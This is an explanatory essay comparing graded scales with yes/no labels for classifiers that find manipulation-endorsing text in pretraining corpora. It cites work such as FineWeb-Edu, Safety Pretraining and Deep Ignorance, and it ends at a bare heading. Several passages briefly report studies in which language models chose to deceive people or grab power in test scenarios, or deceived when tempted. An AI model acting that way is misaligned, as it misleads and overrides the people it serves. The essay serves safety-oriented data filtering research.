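# Graded scales and yes/no labels for scoring endorsement of manipulation in pretraining corpora

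## What is being scored, and what a label is for

A language model gets most of its training from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that developers gather mainly from the web. Some of that text recommends manipulating people. Little of it looks sinister. It appears in negotiation columns, sales training and management guides, among many documents on the same subjects that don't recommend manipulation. To find this advice, a developer needs a program that scores every document, and must first decide what kind of judgement the program should imitate. It could imitate a grade, usually from 0 to 5, where higher means worse, or a yes/no label. The developer could also record a text's attitude to manipulation separately from the harm the manipulation would do.

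The worry behind this scoring is that models learn conduct as well as facts from their training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a related case. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed only in their content about AI systems, then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of them a misaligned act such as deceiving people or grabbing power. On one set of questions, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned act 45% of the time, while a model trained on a corpus with most writing about AI removed chose it 31% of the time. This result only makes the worry plausible, because the study varied writing about AI, and advice on manipulating people may have a different effect.

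### From a judge's label to a changed corpus

It costs too much to have people, or the best language models, read a whole pretraining corpus, so developers carefully label a sample and train a cheap model to copy the labels. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) describes a complete pipeline of this kind.

They started with a rubric, the written instructions that define each label, and a judge model, a large language model prompted with that rubric. Their judge, from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, gave each piece in a sample of web text a safety score from 0 to 5 and a brief reason. They then trained a corpus classifier on about 10,000 labelled examples. The classifier they chose has 137 million parameters, small enough to run over the whole corpus. They also ran a mid-sized language model with the same rubric and took the higher of the two scores, to miss as little unsafe text as possible.

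Once every document has a score, a rule has to turn the scores into changes to the corpus. Maini and colleagues kept only documents with score 0 in one version of their training data. They also had a language model rewrite harmful documents to explain the danger, turned documents at levels 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and inserted a warning tag into harmful passages they kept. Other developers might prefer to downweight a document, which means keeping it but sampling it less often or reducing its weight in the training loss.

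Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, built a similar pipeline that uses categories. GPT-4 Omni, given a long prompt, sorted 3 million web pages into Safe, Topical and Toxic under five kinds of harm. They then selected about 250,000 of those pages to train HarmFormer, a 149-million-parameter classifier.

Small classifiers can process only a short stretch of text, 1,024 tokens (word fragments) in HarmFormer's case. Maini and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and gave each document the score of its worst chunk. A textbook chapter can therefore get its score from the one page that describes a scam, scored separately from the page of warnings that follows.

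### Manipulation, and writing that approves of it

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each leaves something out. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips don't count, since the target usually notices them. If it has to be trickery, peer pressure doesn't count. Joel Rudinow proposed a combined definition in 1978, in which a person attempts to manipulate someone by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. The standard objection is that this definition doesn't explain what the two methods have in common. That hardly matters for labelling documents, because a judge model only has to recognise cases of manipulation.

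Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness. Recent work on AI uses similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as social influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers evidence the target can weigh, and with coercion, which restricts the target's options by force. They also distinguish harm from the process of manipulation from harm from its outcome. They argue that the process always does some harm because it subverts the target's reasoning, while harm from the outcome depends on whether the manipulation succeeds and what the target loses. A label for seriousness has to capture something close to this second harm, namely how much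 damage the practice would do to the person it is used on.

A text can contain manipulation without endorsing it. Depiction shows someone manipulating someone else, as a novel might. Discussion reports, analyses or criticises the practice. Endorsement approves of or recommends it. Mendu and colleagues drew nearly the same distinction for other harms. Their Topical class holds news, scholarship and health resources about a harm, and their Toxic class holds text that promotes it. They complain that tools with only a safe/toxic choice can flag a medical article on suicide prevention because it contains the word "self-harm". Even so, most of their own classifier's false alarms were pages that merely reported someone else's hateful statements or a violent incident.

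### Six invented documents

The six documents in this table are inventions, made up so that different labelling schemes can face the same material.

| Document | Contents | Treatment of the manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A news report on a firm fined for pressure selling | Discussion: reports it |
| B | A textbook chapter on manipulation tactics and defences against them | Discussion: explains it and warns |
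| C | A novel scene in which a con man wins, without comment | Depiction |
| D | A negotiation column whose author tells readers to invent a rival bid | Endorsement |
| E | A management guide that recommends isolating staff until they resign, worded as "performance culture" | Endorsement |
| F | A sales manual with scripts for exploiting bereaved customers | Endorsement |

D, E and F all recommend manipulation, but they differ a good deal in how much it would harm the victim. The other party in D probably overpays. The employee in E is frozen out for weeks and then loses their job, and the customer in F loses money when grief has left them least able to object. E is also the most open to dispute over what counts as manipulation. An isolated employee notices the isolation, so a rubric that required hidden influence might not count the guide as manipulative. It counts under Rudinow's wording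 if one accepts that needing one's colleagues is a weakness a manager can play on. C is awkward to score because neither its characters nor its author recommends or condemns the con.

A word list can work when the target is a topic. Tice and colleagues used a two-stage blocklist to remove writing about AI, and it flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. Endorsement is not a topic, and the obvious words for a manipulation list ("manipulate", "gaslighting", "pressure selling", "victim") appear in A and B, whose writers disapprove of manipulation. D is written in terms of leverage and competing offers, and E in terms of standards and accountability, so the list would remove the warnings and keep the advice.

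Some measurements support this, though they cover unsafe text in general. Maini and colleagues compared their judge's labels with a profanity checker of a type that developers have used on pretraining data. The checker caught 3% of the documents the judge had scored 1 or higher, and 9% of those it had scored 3 or higher. Polite advice that recommends manipulation contains, if anything, less for such a checker to catch.

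### Label, score and action

People often use "the score" of a document to mean any of three different things: the judge model's judgement of a sample document, the number the classifier outputs for every document, or the treatment the document then receives.

The form of the label does not determine how a developer treats the documents. A developer with a 0-to-5 scale usually still makes a yes/no decision, by choosing a cutoff score at or above which a document counts as harmful. A developer with a yes/no flag can treat documents gradually, for instance by sampling them less often as the classifier's output rises, but what that output measures is a problem for this approach.

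A classifier trained on yes/no labels still outputs a number between 0 and 1. Write *y* for the label (1 for yes, 0 for no) and *p* for the output. The usual training procedure adjusts the classifier to make this loss small:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For a group of documents that the classifier cannot tell apart, the average loss is lowest when *p* equals the share labeled yes, so *p* estimates how likely the judge would be to say yes. The formula does not include seriousness. D and F both enter it as *y* = 1, so the classifier has no information that one is worse. D, the haggling tip, might well score 0.95 because its author bluntly says to invent a bid, while F, which is about exploiting widows, scores 0.70 because its scripts are full of condolences. Ranking by *p* would then make D look worse than F.

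The same problem arises in commercial content filters. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the filters for Gemini models rate content as having a high, medium, low or negligible probability of being unsafe, and block it based on that probability, regardless of severity. The ratings therefore express confidence that content is unsafe, not how harmful it is. The page compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up" and explains that the first may be more likely to be unsafe, while the second may be more severe. Google's *Safety and content filters*, written for its cloud customers, describes filters that give separate scores for probability and severity.

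Even as a measure of confidence, *p* can be far too high if training gave extra weight to harmful documents. Developers often multiply the loss on these documents because they are rare, and the classifier might otherwise answer "no" to everything. Maini and colleagues used a factor of 100 for their larger classifiers. In a yes/no classifier, a weight of *w* on the positive examples moves the output that minimizes the loss from the true share *q* to *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*). With *w* = 100, a kind of document that the judge flags 5% of the time would score 0.84, so that score does not mean an 84% chance of endorsement.

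Graded labels give a classifier information about seriousness if the rubric defines the levels that way, but the classifier's output can still mix seriousness with confidence. A classifier trained by regression to predict the level tends towards the average level of similar documents, so an output of 2.5 may mean middling seriousness or an even chance of 0 and 5. Maini and colleagues instead trained theirs to choose among the six levels as separate classes, and found that this worked better than regression with rounding. That method yields a probability for each level, which keeps confidence and level separate until someone reduces the six probabilities to one number.

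### Precision, recall and the base rate

A classifier's precision is the share of the documents it flags that have the property, and its recall is the share of documents with the property that it flags. Both are measured against labels treated as correct, which in these pipelines often come from the judge model. HarmFormer's published precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.81 measure agreement with its judge. The judge had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 when checked against two human experts on 491 pages.

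Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of the corpus that truly has the property. If *r* is recall, *b* the base rate and *f* the share of innocent documents that the classifier flags by mistake, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A classifier that catches 80% of endorsements and wrongly flags 5% of everything else has a precision of 94% on a test set where half the documents are endorsements. The same classifier's precision drops to 40% in a corpus where 4% are endorsements, and to 14% where 1% are. HarmFormer's 0.88 would probably fall on a whole corpus for this reason, because Mendu and colleagues thinned out the safe pages before splitting their data into training and test sets, which made harmful pages far more common there than on the web.

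Their judge labelled 4.1% of pages Toxic in Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, and 2.1% and 3.9% in C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned-up corpora drawn from it. It labelled 3.4%, 6.8% and 10.6% Topical, respectively. In both cleaned-up corpora, discussion of harm was far more common than promotion of it. A scorer that flagged every Toxic or Topical page in FineWeb as promoting harm would be right only about a quarter of the time. The base rate for endorsement of manipulation is unknown, and there is no particular reason to think it matches any of these figures.

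### What stands in for direct evidence

Searches up to October 2026 found no published classifier that scores a whole pretraining corpus for endorsement of manipulation. The closest work measures manipulative or deceptive behavior instead. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a scorer for five persuasion devices, including false urgency and stacked-up endorsements, in text written to sway AI systems that rank products. It looks for the use of manipulation, as in an advertisement with a fake countdown, which manipulates its reader without recommending manipulation to anyone. D does recommend manipulation, though it may be entirely honest with its reader. *DECOR* (2026) describes a method for detecting deception in language models' responses. Akbulut and colleagues also studied a model's behavior, in conversations with people about policy, money and health.

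The evidence on labels has to come from neighbouring tasks instead, such as scoring educational quality (the 0-to-5 scale behind the FineWeb-Edu corpus), rating safety and classifying toxicity. How these pipelines work should carry over well, because a classifier learns to reproduce labels in the same way whatever they mean. Measured accuracy should carry over less well, because a small classifier can often detect slurs and pornography from vocabulary alone, while the management guide in E contains little more to detect than phrases like "performance culture".

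## The case for a graded scale

Some manipulative advice does far more damage than the rest, and people who favour a graded scale want the label to record the difference. The negotiation column that recommends inventing a rival bid (D) might get a 1 or a 2, and the sales manual with scripts for exploiting the bereaved (F) a 5. A developer can turn grades into yes/no labels at any time by choosing a cutoff, but can't recover grades from yes/no labels without labelling the sample again. So it seems sensible to collect grades first and put off the yes/no decision until someone has to remove documents.

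### FineWeb-Edu

The 0-to-5 design comes from a project with a more cheerful purpose, finding web pages that teach something. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how a team at the AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and then extracted an educational part called FineWeb-Edu. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, judge about 450,000 pages for their usefulness in teaching up to grade-school level. The judge started from zero and added points:

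| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1st | Some basic information on educational topics, even among advertisements |
| 2nd | Material that bears on education but fits its standards loosely, perhaps superficial or disorganised |
| 3rd | Coherent text that suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula |
| 4th | Substantial, focused teaching material, like a textbook chapter with exercises |
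| 5th | Outstanding teaching material, easy to follow and free of anything irrelevant |

The judge also had to justify the total in up to 100 words before giving it. Penedo and colleagues tried several prompt formats and found that adding points worked best. They attribute this to the judge being able to consider one criterion at a time, whereas a single overall rating makes it fit the page into a ready-made category. But the criteria aren't really separate. The second describes a rather poor page, so a judge that awards five points to a fine textbook chapter must be treating the criteria as successive levels. Adding points also suits scoring educational value better than scoring endorsement, because one cruel recommendation can be enough to make a text serious.

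To copy the judge with less computation, the team used an embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers that represents its content. They froze the model's weights and trained only a regression head on top of it, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get one score. The team then rounded the score to a whole level. Running this classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips.

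The team then chose a cutoff by training small language models on the text that different cutoffs kept. A cutoff of 3 gave the best average result. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer web report on the project, adds that higher cutoffs improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly hurt scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. The cutoff of 3 removed 92% of the corpus and left 1.3 trillion tokens. A cutoff of 2 also did well and left 5.4 trillion, so the team released that set too.

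In a longer run with the cutoff at 3, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 57% and 46%.

Hugging Face reports an F1 of 82% for the classifier at a cutoff of 3. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum. The 82% overstates how well the classifier finds educational pages. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the model's documentation, tabulates the judge's levels against the classifier's for 46,867 pages held out of training. Those counts give an F1 of 68% for educational pages and 97% for everything else. The average of the two is 83%, so the published figure is probably such an average. Someone looking for rare harmful pages would care about the F1 for those pages alone, which corresponds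 to the 68% here.

The same counts give the classifier's accuracy at other cuts:

| Cut | Share of pages the judge put there or higher | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.3% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 76.3% | 61.7% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 62.9% | 32.9% |

With a cutoff of 4, the classifier misses two thirds of the pages that the judge scored 4 or higher, partly because regression pulls extreme scores towards the middle. This loss is tolerable for educational text, because there is plenty more at level 3. It would be more serious on a scale of harm, because developers most want to find the pages at levels 4 and 5.

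### Do judges and people put pages in the same order?

Everything so far measures agreement with Llama, which could itself be wrong. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) checked judge models against people, using a method called JQL and FineWeb-Edu's rubric. They took 100 pages from each of levels 0 to 4 and all 11 pages they had at level 5, and three people from a pool of 15 rated each page. They then translated the pages into 35 languages and had a range of judge models rate them.

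The people needed training, because in a pilot without it some of them misunderstood the task despite having the written rubric. After a training session, at least two of the three raters agreed on 78.5% of pages. On 14% of pages, the highest and lowest ratings were more than two levels apart, which is a lot on a six-level scale. Ali and colleagues examined the widest disagreements and concluded that the educational value of those pages was a matter of opinion. Raters would probably disagree at least as much about the management guide in E.

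Ali and colleagues compared judges by Spearman correlation, which depends only on how two raters rank the same documents. It equals 1 if the rankings match and is around 0 if they are unrelated. Gemma-3-27B's results show why they preferred this measure. Gemma tended to score documents one level higher than people did, so it had one of the worst F1 scores for matching the exact level, but it ranked the documents better than any other judge.

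They then trained small classifiers to copy three of the judges. As with the judges themselves, some classifiers scored higher than others, but their rankings correlated above 0.87. A cut at 3 therefore keeps different amounts of text depending on the judge, and Ali and colleagues argue that such a cut isn't generally valid unless experiments support it. They used percentiles instead, keeping a page only if all three classifiers placed it above the 60th or the 70th percentile of their own scores. On average over 13 languages, the stricter rule kept 15.8% less text than an existing rule-based filter and improved benchmark results by 6.7%. The looser rule kept 4.8% more text than the existing filter and improved results by 4.3%.

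This is good evidence that a judge can rank documents even when its absolute scores are inaccurate, but it applies only partly to manipulation. Ali and colleagues suggest that their method would work for any criterion, including adult content, but they tested it on educational value, on which nearly every page can be ranked. If 99% of pages don't endorse manipulation, those pages have no meaningful order. Percentile cutoffs can also remove many pages unnecessarily. If a developer removes the worst 5% of a corpus in which 1% of pages endorse manipulation, at least four fifths of the pages removed will not endorse it.

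### Rating documents singly or in pairs

A developer who mainly wants a ranking could skip levels and ask the judge which of two documents is worse. *QuRating* (2024) used this pairwise method for four kinds of quality, including educational value and writing style. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, argue for rating each document by itself. They had GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on 13 specific criteria and an overall score, for $13,858. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reproduce the ratings.

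One of their reasons is that comparing documents in pairs takes far more judgements than rating them singly. Rating *N* documents takes *N* judgements, while comparing each document with every other takes *N*(*N* − 1) if the judge sees each pair in both orders, or about 1.3 billion for their 35,700 documents. That figure overstates the problem, because a developer can compare a sample of pairs and train a classifier on the results, as *QuRating* did.

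Peng and colleagues make a better argument about close calls. They could see hardly any difference between the three documents that *QuRating*'s method ranked highest for writing style, and they say that people struggle to choose in such cases. If all three are good enough, a developer should accept all three, and rating each document separately allows that. Peng and colleagues also found documents in the middle of *QuRating*'s rankings with almost the same pairwise score but overall ratings from 3 to 5. They take this as a failure of the pairwise method, but it could equally be noise in their own ratings, and they compared only ten documents from the middle of each ranking.

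They also offer a mathematical reason, which in simplified form is

1 − NDCG ≤ *C*√*L*

NDCG measures how good a ranking is, with 1 for a perfect order and extra weight on the top of the list. *L* is the classifier's total squared error against the judge's ratings, and *C* is a constant for a given set of documents. As the errors on single documents shrink, the ranking has to improve. But Peng and colleagues trained their model to write out the ratings as text rather than to minimise squared error, so the bound doesn't directly cover it. The bound also assumes the judge's ratings are correct.

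*QuRating* warns that the gap between pairwise and single ratings will vary with the judge and the prompt, so neither method is better in general. For manipulation, single rating has an advantage that Peng and colleagues don't mention. If 1% of documents endorse manipulation, about 98% of random pairs contain no endorsement, so asking which document in those pairs is worse makes no sense. Comparison could still help order documents that a first pass has flagged, because most people would find it easier to agree that F is worse than D than to agree that D is a 2.

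### What a developer can do with grades

Grades are practical because one round of labelling supports many cuts. Hugging Face published two corpora from one set of scores, and anyone who stores the scores can make a third without running a classifier again. This matters more for manipulation than for education, because nobody yet knows how much text endorsing manipulation a corpus can contain before a model's behaviour changes. A developer might start by removing only documents like F, find that the model still gives manipulative advice, and lower the cut until documents like D are removed too. Moving the threshold of a yes/no classifier wouldn't do this, because its output measures confidence, not seriousness. The classifier's accuracy limits this flexibility. The scores support a cut at 4 in principle, but the table above shows that the classifier is poor at making it.

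Grades also let a developer treat levels differently, as Maini and colleagues did when they turned only their two worst levels into dialogues in which an assistant refuses. A developer could remove F, sample E less often and leave D alone, though the choice of weights is a separate problem. This makes sense only if the levels mark real differences in what a model learns. For quality they do. Peng and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens from each level of their overall score and averaged the results over ten tests:

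| Training text | Average result |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 38.4 |
| Level 2 | 43.4 |
| Level 3 | 44.6 |
| Level 4 | 47.9 |
| Level 5 | 49.1 |
| Random selection | 44.9 |

The results rise at every level, but very unevenly. Going from 1 to 2 adds 5.0 points, while going from 2 to 3 adds 1.2. The levels therefore show only order, and a developer shouldn't assume that a document at level 4 matters twice as much as one at level 2. It is also not known whether levels of endorsement would produce a similar gradient in a model's conduct, and they may well not. A model might pick up the habit of deceiving people as easily from a thousand haggling tips as from a thousand scripts like F.

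Graded scores can also show differences between corpora that a yes/no label would hide. In Peng and colleagues' data, 81% of documents from Common Crawl and 83% from the question-and-answer network StackExchange have an overall score of 4 or 5. A yes/no label with the cut at 4 would make the two sources look alike, but 32% of the Common Crawl documents score 5, compared with only 11% of the StackExchange documents. Similarly, two corpora could have the same share of documents that endorse manipulation, even if those documents mostly offer negotiation tricks in one corpus and advice on defrauding old people in the other.

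A distribution of scores is only as accurate as the classifier that produces it, and classifiers are sensitive to topic. Penedo and colleagues found that filtering with their classifier raised the share of pages about education and history and lowered the share about business, finance and law. A classifier for endorsement might have the opposite bias and give high scores to sales pages in general.

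### What a yes/no split loses

Statisticians have long objected to splitting measurements into two groups. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of four people spread along a scale, two on each side of a cut. After the split, the middle two count as different although they are close together, and each counts as identical to someone much further away. A cut at 3 on a scale of harm likewise puts scores of 2.9 and 3.1 in different groups, and 3.1 in the same group as 5.

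The size of the loss is easy to work out if the trait follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Write *t* for the trait, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the flag *g* equal 1 when *t* is at or above a cut *c* and 0 otherwise, and let *p* now stand for the share flagged. Since *t* has a mean of 0, its covariance with *g* is the average of *t* × *g*, which comes to

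∫ *t* φ(*t*) d*t*, taken from *c* to infinity, = φ(*c*)

where φ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve. The standard deviation of *g* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The correlation between the trait and its own flag is therefore

φ(*c*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

*Artificial Dichotomization*, a chapter of an online statistics text, gives the same formula. If another variable is linearly related to the trait, its correlation with the flag equals its correlation with the trait multiplied by this factor.

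| Share flagged | Factor | A correlation of 0.40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Top 5% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Top 1% | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The rarer a yes/no flag is, the more it weakens correlations, and flags for harmful text are rare. Suppose a developer wanted to know whether the seriousness of the advice in a training set predicts how manipulative the trained model is. If the developer flagged only the most serious 1% of the advice, the measured correlation would be about a quarter of the true one, and the developer might well conclude that there was no relationship. In an example by MacCallum and colleagues with 50 simulated people, splitting the scores at the median reduced a correlation from 0.30 to 0.21, and it was no longer statistically significant.

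In real data, splitting a scale in two can weaken a correlation more than the formula predicts. Morera, Dane’el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, related people's health literacy to how accurately they read food labels. The correlation was 0.30 with the full scores and 0.14 after the researchers split people into high and low groups, with 31% in the high group. The formula predicts about 0.23. Part of the gap is probably because the relation was curved. Label accuracy rose with literacy up to a score of about 5 out of 9, flattened out at 6 and 7, and fell at 8 and 9, a pattern that a two-way split can't represent.

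A graded scale still allows a yes/no decision at the end. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, guidance for cancer researchers, accepts that doctors need categories to make decisions but objects to using them in the earlier analysis. It adds that using two categories loses more information than using three or more. Supporters of graded labels can adopt the same position by grading the documents, analyzing the grades, and only then applying a cutoff.

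### When most pages score zero

The figures of 0.47 and 0.27, which seem to count strongly against a yes/no flag on manipulation, are based on the assumption of a bell curve. Under that assumption, almost every web page would contain some manipulation, and most would contain close to the average amount. But pages such as recipes and bus timetables contain none.

Even educational scores don't fit the curve well. In Hugging Face's held-out sample, the judge scored only 12% of pages at 0 and 57% at 1, with a long thin tail above. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.57 between the score and a flag for pages at level 3 or higher, which make up 9.3% of the sample, but the correlation calculated from the actual counts is 0.72.

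Manipulation would depart from the curve much further. Suppose a share *b* of documents endorses manipulation and the rest score exactly 0. Among the documents that endorse it, let the scores have mean *m* and variance *v*. A flag on every document above 0 then has a covariance of *b*(1 − *b*)*m* with the score. The variance of the flag is *b*(1 − *b*) and the variance of the score is *bv* + *b*(1 − *b*)*m*², so the correlation is

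*m*√(1 − *b*) / √(*v* + (1 − *b*)*m*²)

If 1% of documents endorse manipulation and levels 1 to 5 are equally common among them, *m* is 3, *v* is 2, and the correlation between the flag and the graded score is 0.90. The normal formula gives 0.27 for a flag that marks the same share of documents, but it assumes a bell curve, which manipulation scores across a corpus wouldn't follow. MacCallum and colleagues accept that a split may be justified where the underlying trait really has two values, which is close to this case.

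But the 0.90 overstates how useful the flag is. It is high because nearly all the variation in such a corpus lies between documents that score 0 and documents that don't. Every document in the 1% that endorse manipulation has the same flag, so the flag can't distinguish D from F. That hardly matters to a developer who plans to remove everything that endorses manipulation, but it makes the flag useless to one who wants to remove F and keep D.

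Getting those grades takes a lot of labelling when the text is rare. If 1% of pages endorse manipulation, a random sample as large as FineWeb-Edu's contains about 4,500 of them, or 900 for each level from 1 to 5 if they are spread evenly. A sample of 10,000, the size Maini and colleagues used for their safety classifier, contains about 100, or 20 for each level, which is very few for teaching a classifier to tell a 3 from a 4. A developer could look for likely cases and label more of them. Ali and colleagues used a method that takes more labelling. They had their judges label up to 500,000 random pages in each language, then picked a training set from them in which the rare scores of 4 and 5 were heavily over-represented. The classifiers they trained on this more balanced set produced more evenly spread scores.

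## The case for a yes/no flag

A developer who removes documents has to keep or drop each one, whatever scale the labels use. Supporters of a yes/no flag argue that the label should define this decision directly. Suppose a judge grades documents from 0 to 5 and the developer removes everything at 3 or higher. Only the boundary between 2 and 3 affects the result, but someone still has to describe the other four boundaries and the judge has to apply them. In Hugging Face's held-out sample for FineWeb-Edu, the judge scored 69% of pages 0 or 1, and the choice between those two scores did not affect which pages met a cutoff of 3.

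A single boundary is also easier to write and teach. The developer decides whether D, the column that recommends inventing a rival bid, counts as harmful, and gives the judge that ruling and others on similar cases. A 0-to-5 rubric needs such rulings at five boundaries, and many of them don't affect whether a document counts as harmful. If one rater would give F, the sales manual, a 4 and another would give it a 5, both would answer yes on a yes/no flag.

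Checking the labels takes less work too. To estimate an error rate to within *e*, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / *e*²

documents in the worst case, where the true rate is 50%. For *e* = 5 percentage points, that means 385 documents near one boundary, or over 1,900 for five. Scarce examples also go further. The 100 or so endorsements that a sample of 10,000 pages might contain would give a graded classifier only about 20 examples per level, but all 100 can teach a yes/no classifier the same boundary.

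In return, the developer has to make up their mind about D before the labelling starts.

### A quality filter that needed no judge

Yes/no labels can take very little work to produce, because a developer can sometimes base them on where a text was published. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing ways of choosing training text, describes a filter built this way. Its team collected about 400,000 documents, half in each class, without rating any of them for quality. The positive class combined OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative class was a random sample of web pages. The team then trained fastText, a small and very fast classifier that works from a text's words, to distinguish the two classes.

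The output of such a classifier has a precise meaning. With equal numbers in the two classes, the training loss from the first section is lowest when

*p* = *f*₊ / (*f*₊ + *f*ᵥ)

where *f*₊ is how common a kind of page is among the positive examples and *f*ᵥ is how common it is on the web. An output of 0.9 means that pages like this one are nine times as common among the positive examples. The classifier therefore measures resemblance to whatever the developer chose as a model of good text.

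The team chose what share of documents to keep, rather than a cutoff on *p*, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the filtered data. Each score below is an average over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Positive examples | Share kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and forum posts | 10% | 41.0 |
| Instructions and forum posts | 15% | 39.8 |
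| Instructions and forum posts | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and web pages | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |

They chose to keep 10% of the documents that reached the filter. Changing the positive examples had a larger effect than doubling the share kept, which suggests that developers should focus more on the examples in each class than on the exact cutoff.

The team also trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens from their corpus and from FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier was trained on grades. On the same tests, the model trained on their corpus scored 48.9 and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 41.9. The result shows that a classifier can rank pages usefully without being trained on grades. It doesn't prove that yes/no labels are better, because the corpora differ in other ways, including how their makers extracted the text from web pages.

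The filter is now two years old, and some later projects, including those of Ali and colleagues and Peng and colleagues, train on a judge's grades instead of a text's origin. But *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still describes it as a method for scoring training data, and other researchers have run their own filters over the corpus it produced.

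### A filter for hazardous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a yes/no classifier to remove harmful text, which is closer to the problem of manipulation. The researchers wanted language models that lacked certain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their filter first checked documents against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with at least two of these terms went to the classifier, and the rest stayed in the corpus.

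The positive class began with scientific papers that experts had picked out as sensitive. Few web pages look like scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. They also added web pages that a larger model had judged sensitive. The negative class contained papers on general biology, texts on subjects such as economics and law, and web pages that the larger model had judged harmless even though they included terms from the list. The researchers trained the classifier on about 67,500 positive and 130,700 negative examples.

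O'Brien and colleagues set the cutoff on the classifier's output at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents for the last stage of training. A cutoff of 0.5, the obvious choice, removed 2%, and the word list by itself would have removed 9%. They chose to remove too much rather than miss sensitive text. A third of the classifier's training examples were positive, probably a far larger share than in the corpus. This inflates the output in the same way as giving extra weight to positive examples, so a score of 0.0105 doesn't mean a 1% chance that a document is sensitive.

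With such a low cutoff, the filter removed a lot of harmless text. Random samples of the removed text include a news story about oil prices that mentioned a Covid variant, an encyclopedia page on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. The filtering still worked. They filtered one model's training data with the word list alone for most of training and with the full filter for the last stage. That model scored 34% on multiple-choice questions about the sensitive subject, compared with 43% for an unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. Its average on four general tests was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's.

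Filtering might work less well for manipulation than for precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is good at suppressing precise knowledge, which a model can only get from a small number of documents. They expect it to work less well on propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. A tendency to recommend manipulation looks more like a propensity.

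Their choice of negative examples is easier to reuse. A classifier trained to tell D, E and F from random web pages could do well just by recognising writing about sales and management. To learn to detect endorsement, it needs negative examples that resemble the positive ones, such as honest negotiation advice, news reports like A and textbook chapters like B. Without them, a yes/no flag can be criticised for lumping discussion of manipulation together with promotion of it.

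### How often people agree on a yes or no

A single boundary is only useful if different people put the same documents on the same side of it. The nearest evidence comes from deception. For *DECOR*, two experts independently labelled 600 responses that a language model gave in scenarios designed to tempt it to deceive. They also labelled the "thought" that the model wrote out before each response. The paper measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

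κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *a* is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.870 for the thoughts and 0.836 for the responses, which is high.

The experts looked for three kinds of deception (inventing facts, hiding risks and being deliberately vague), but their final labels seem to have had only two values. The paper reports the share of cases that count as deceptive, and its kappa is consistent with a yes/no label. In scenarios about education, the experts agreed on 78.3% of responses, and 42.5% of responses were labeled "deceptive". Two people who each said "deceptive" 42.5% of the time at random would agree on 0.425² + 0.575², or 51.1%, of responses. That gives a kappa of 0.556, almost exactly the 0.554 in the paper.

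This 0.554 is far below the figures for the other four subjects, which range from 0.868 to 0.933. *DECOR* attributes the low figure to the difficulty of telling deliberate vagueness from the simplification that teaching requires. Yes/no labels can produce excellent agreement, but they don't make a vague boundary clear. E would cause similar trouble, since one rater could read "performance culture" as a euphemism for driving people out and another as ordinary management talk. Raters who look for rare endorsements in ordinary business writing may well agree less than *DECOR*'s experts, who saw many clear cases because nearly half of the responses were deceptive.

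### Several narrow questions

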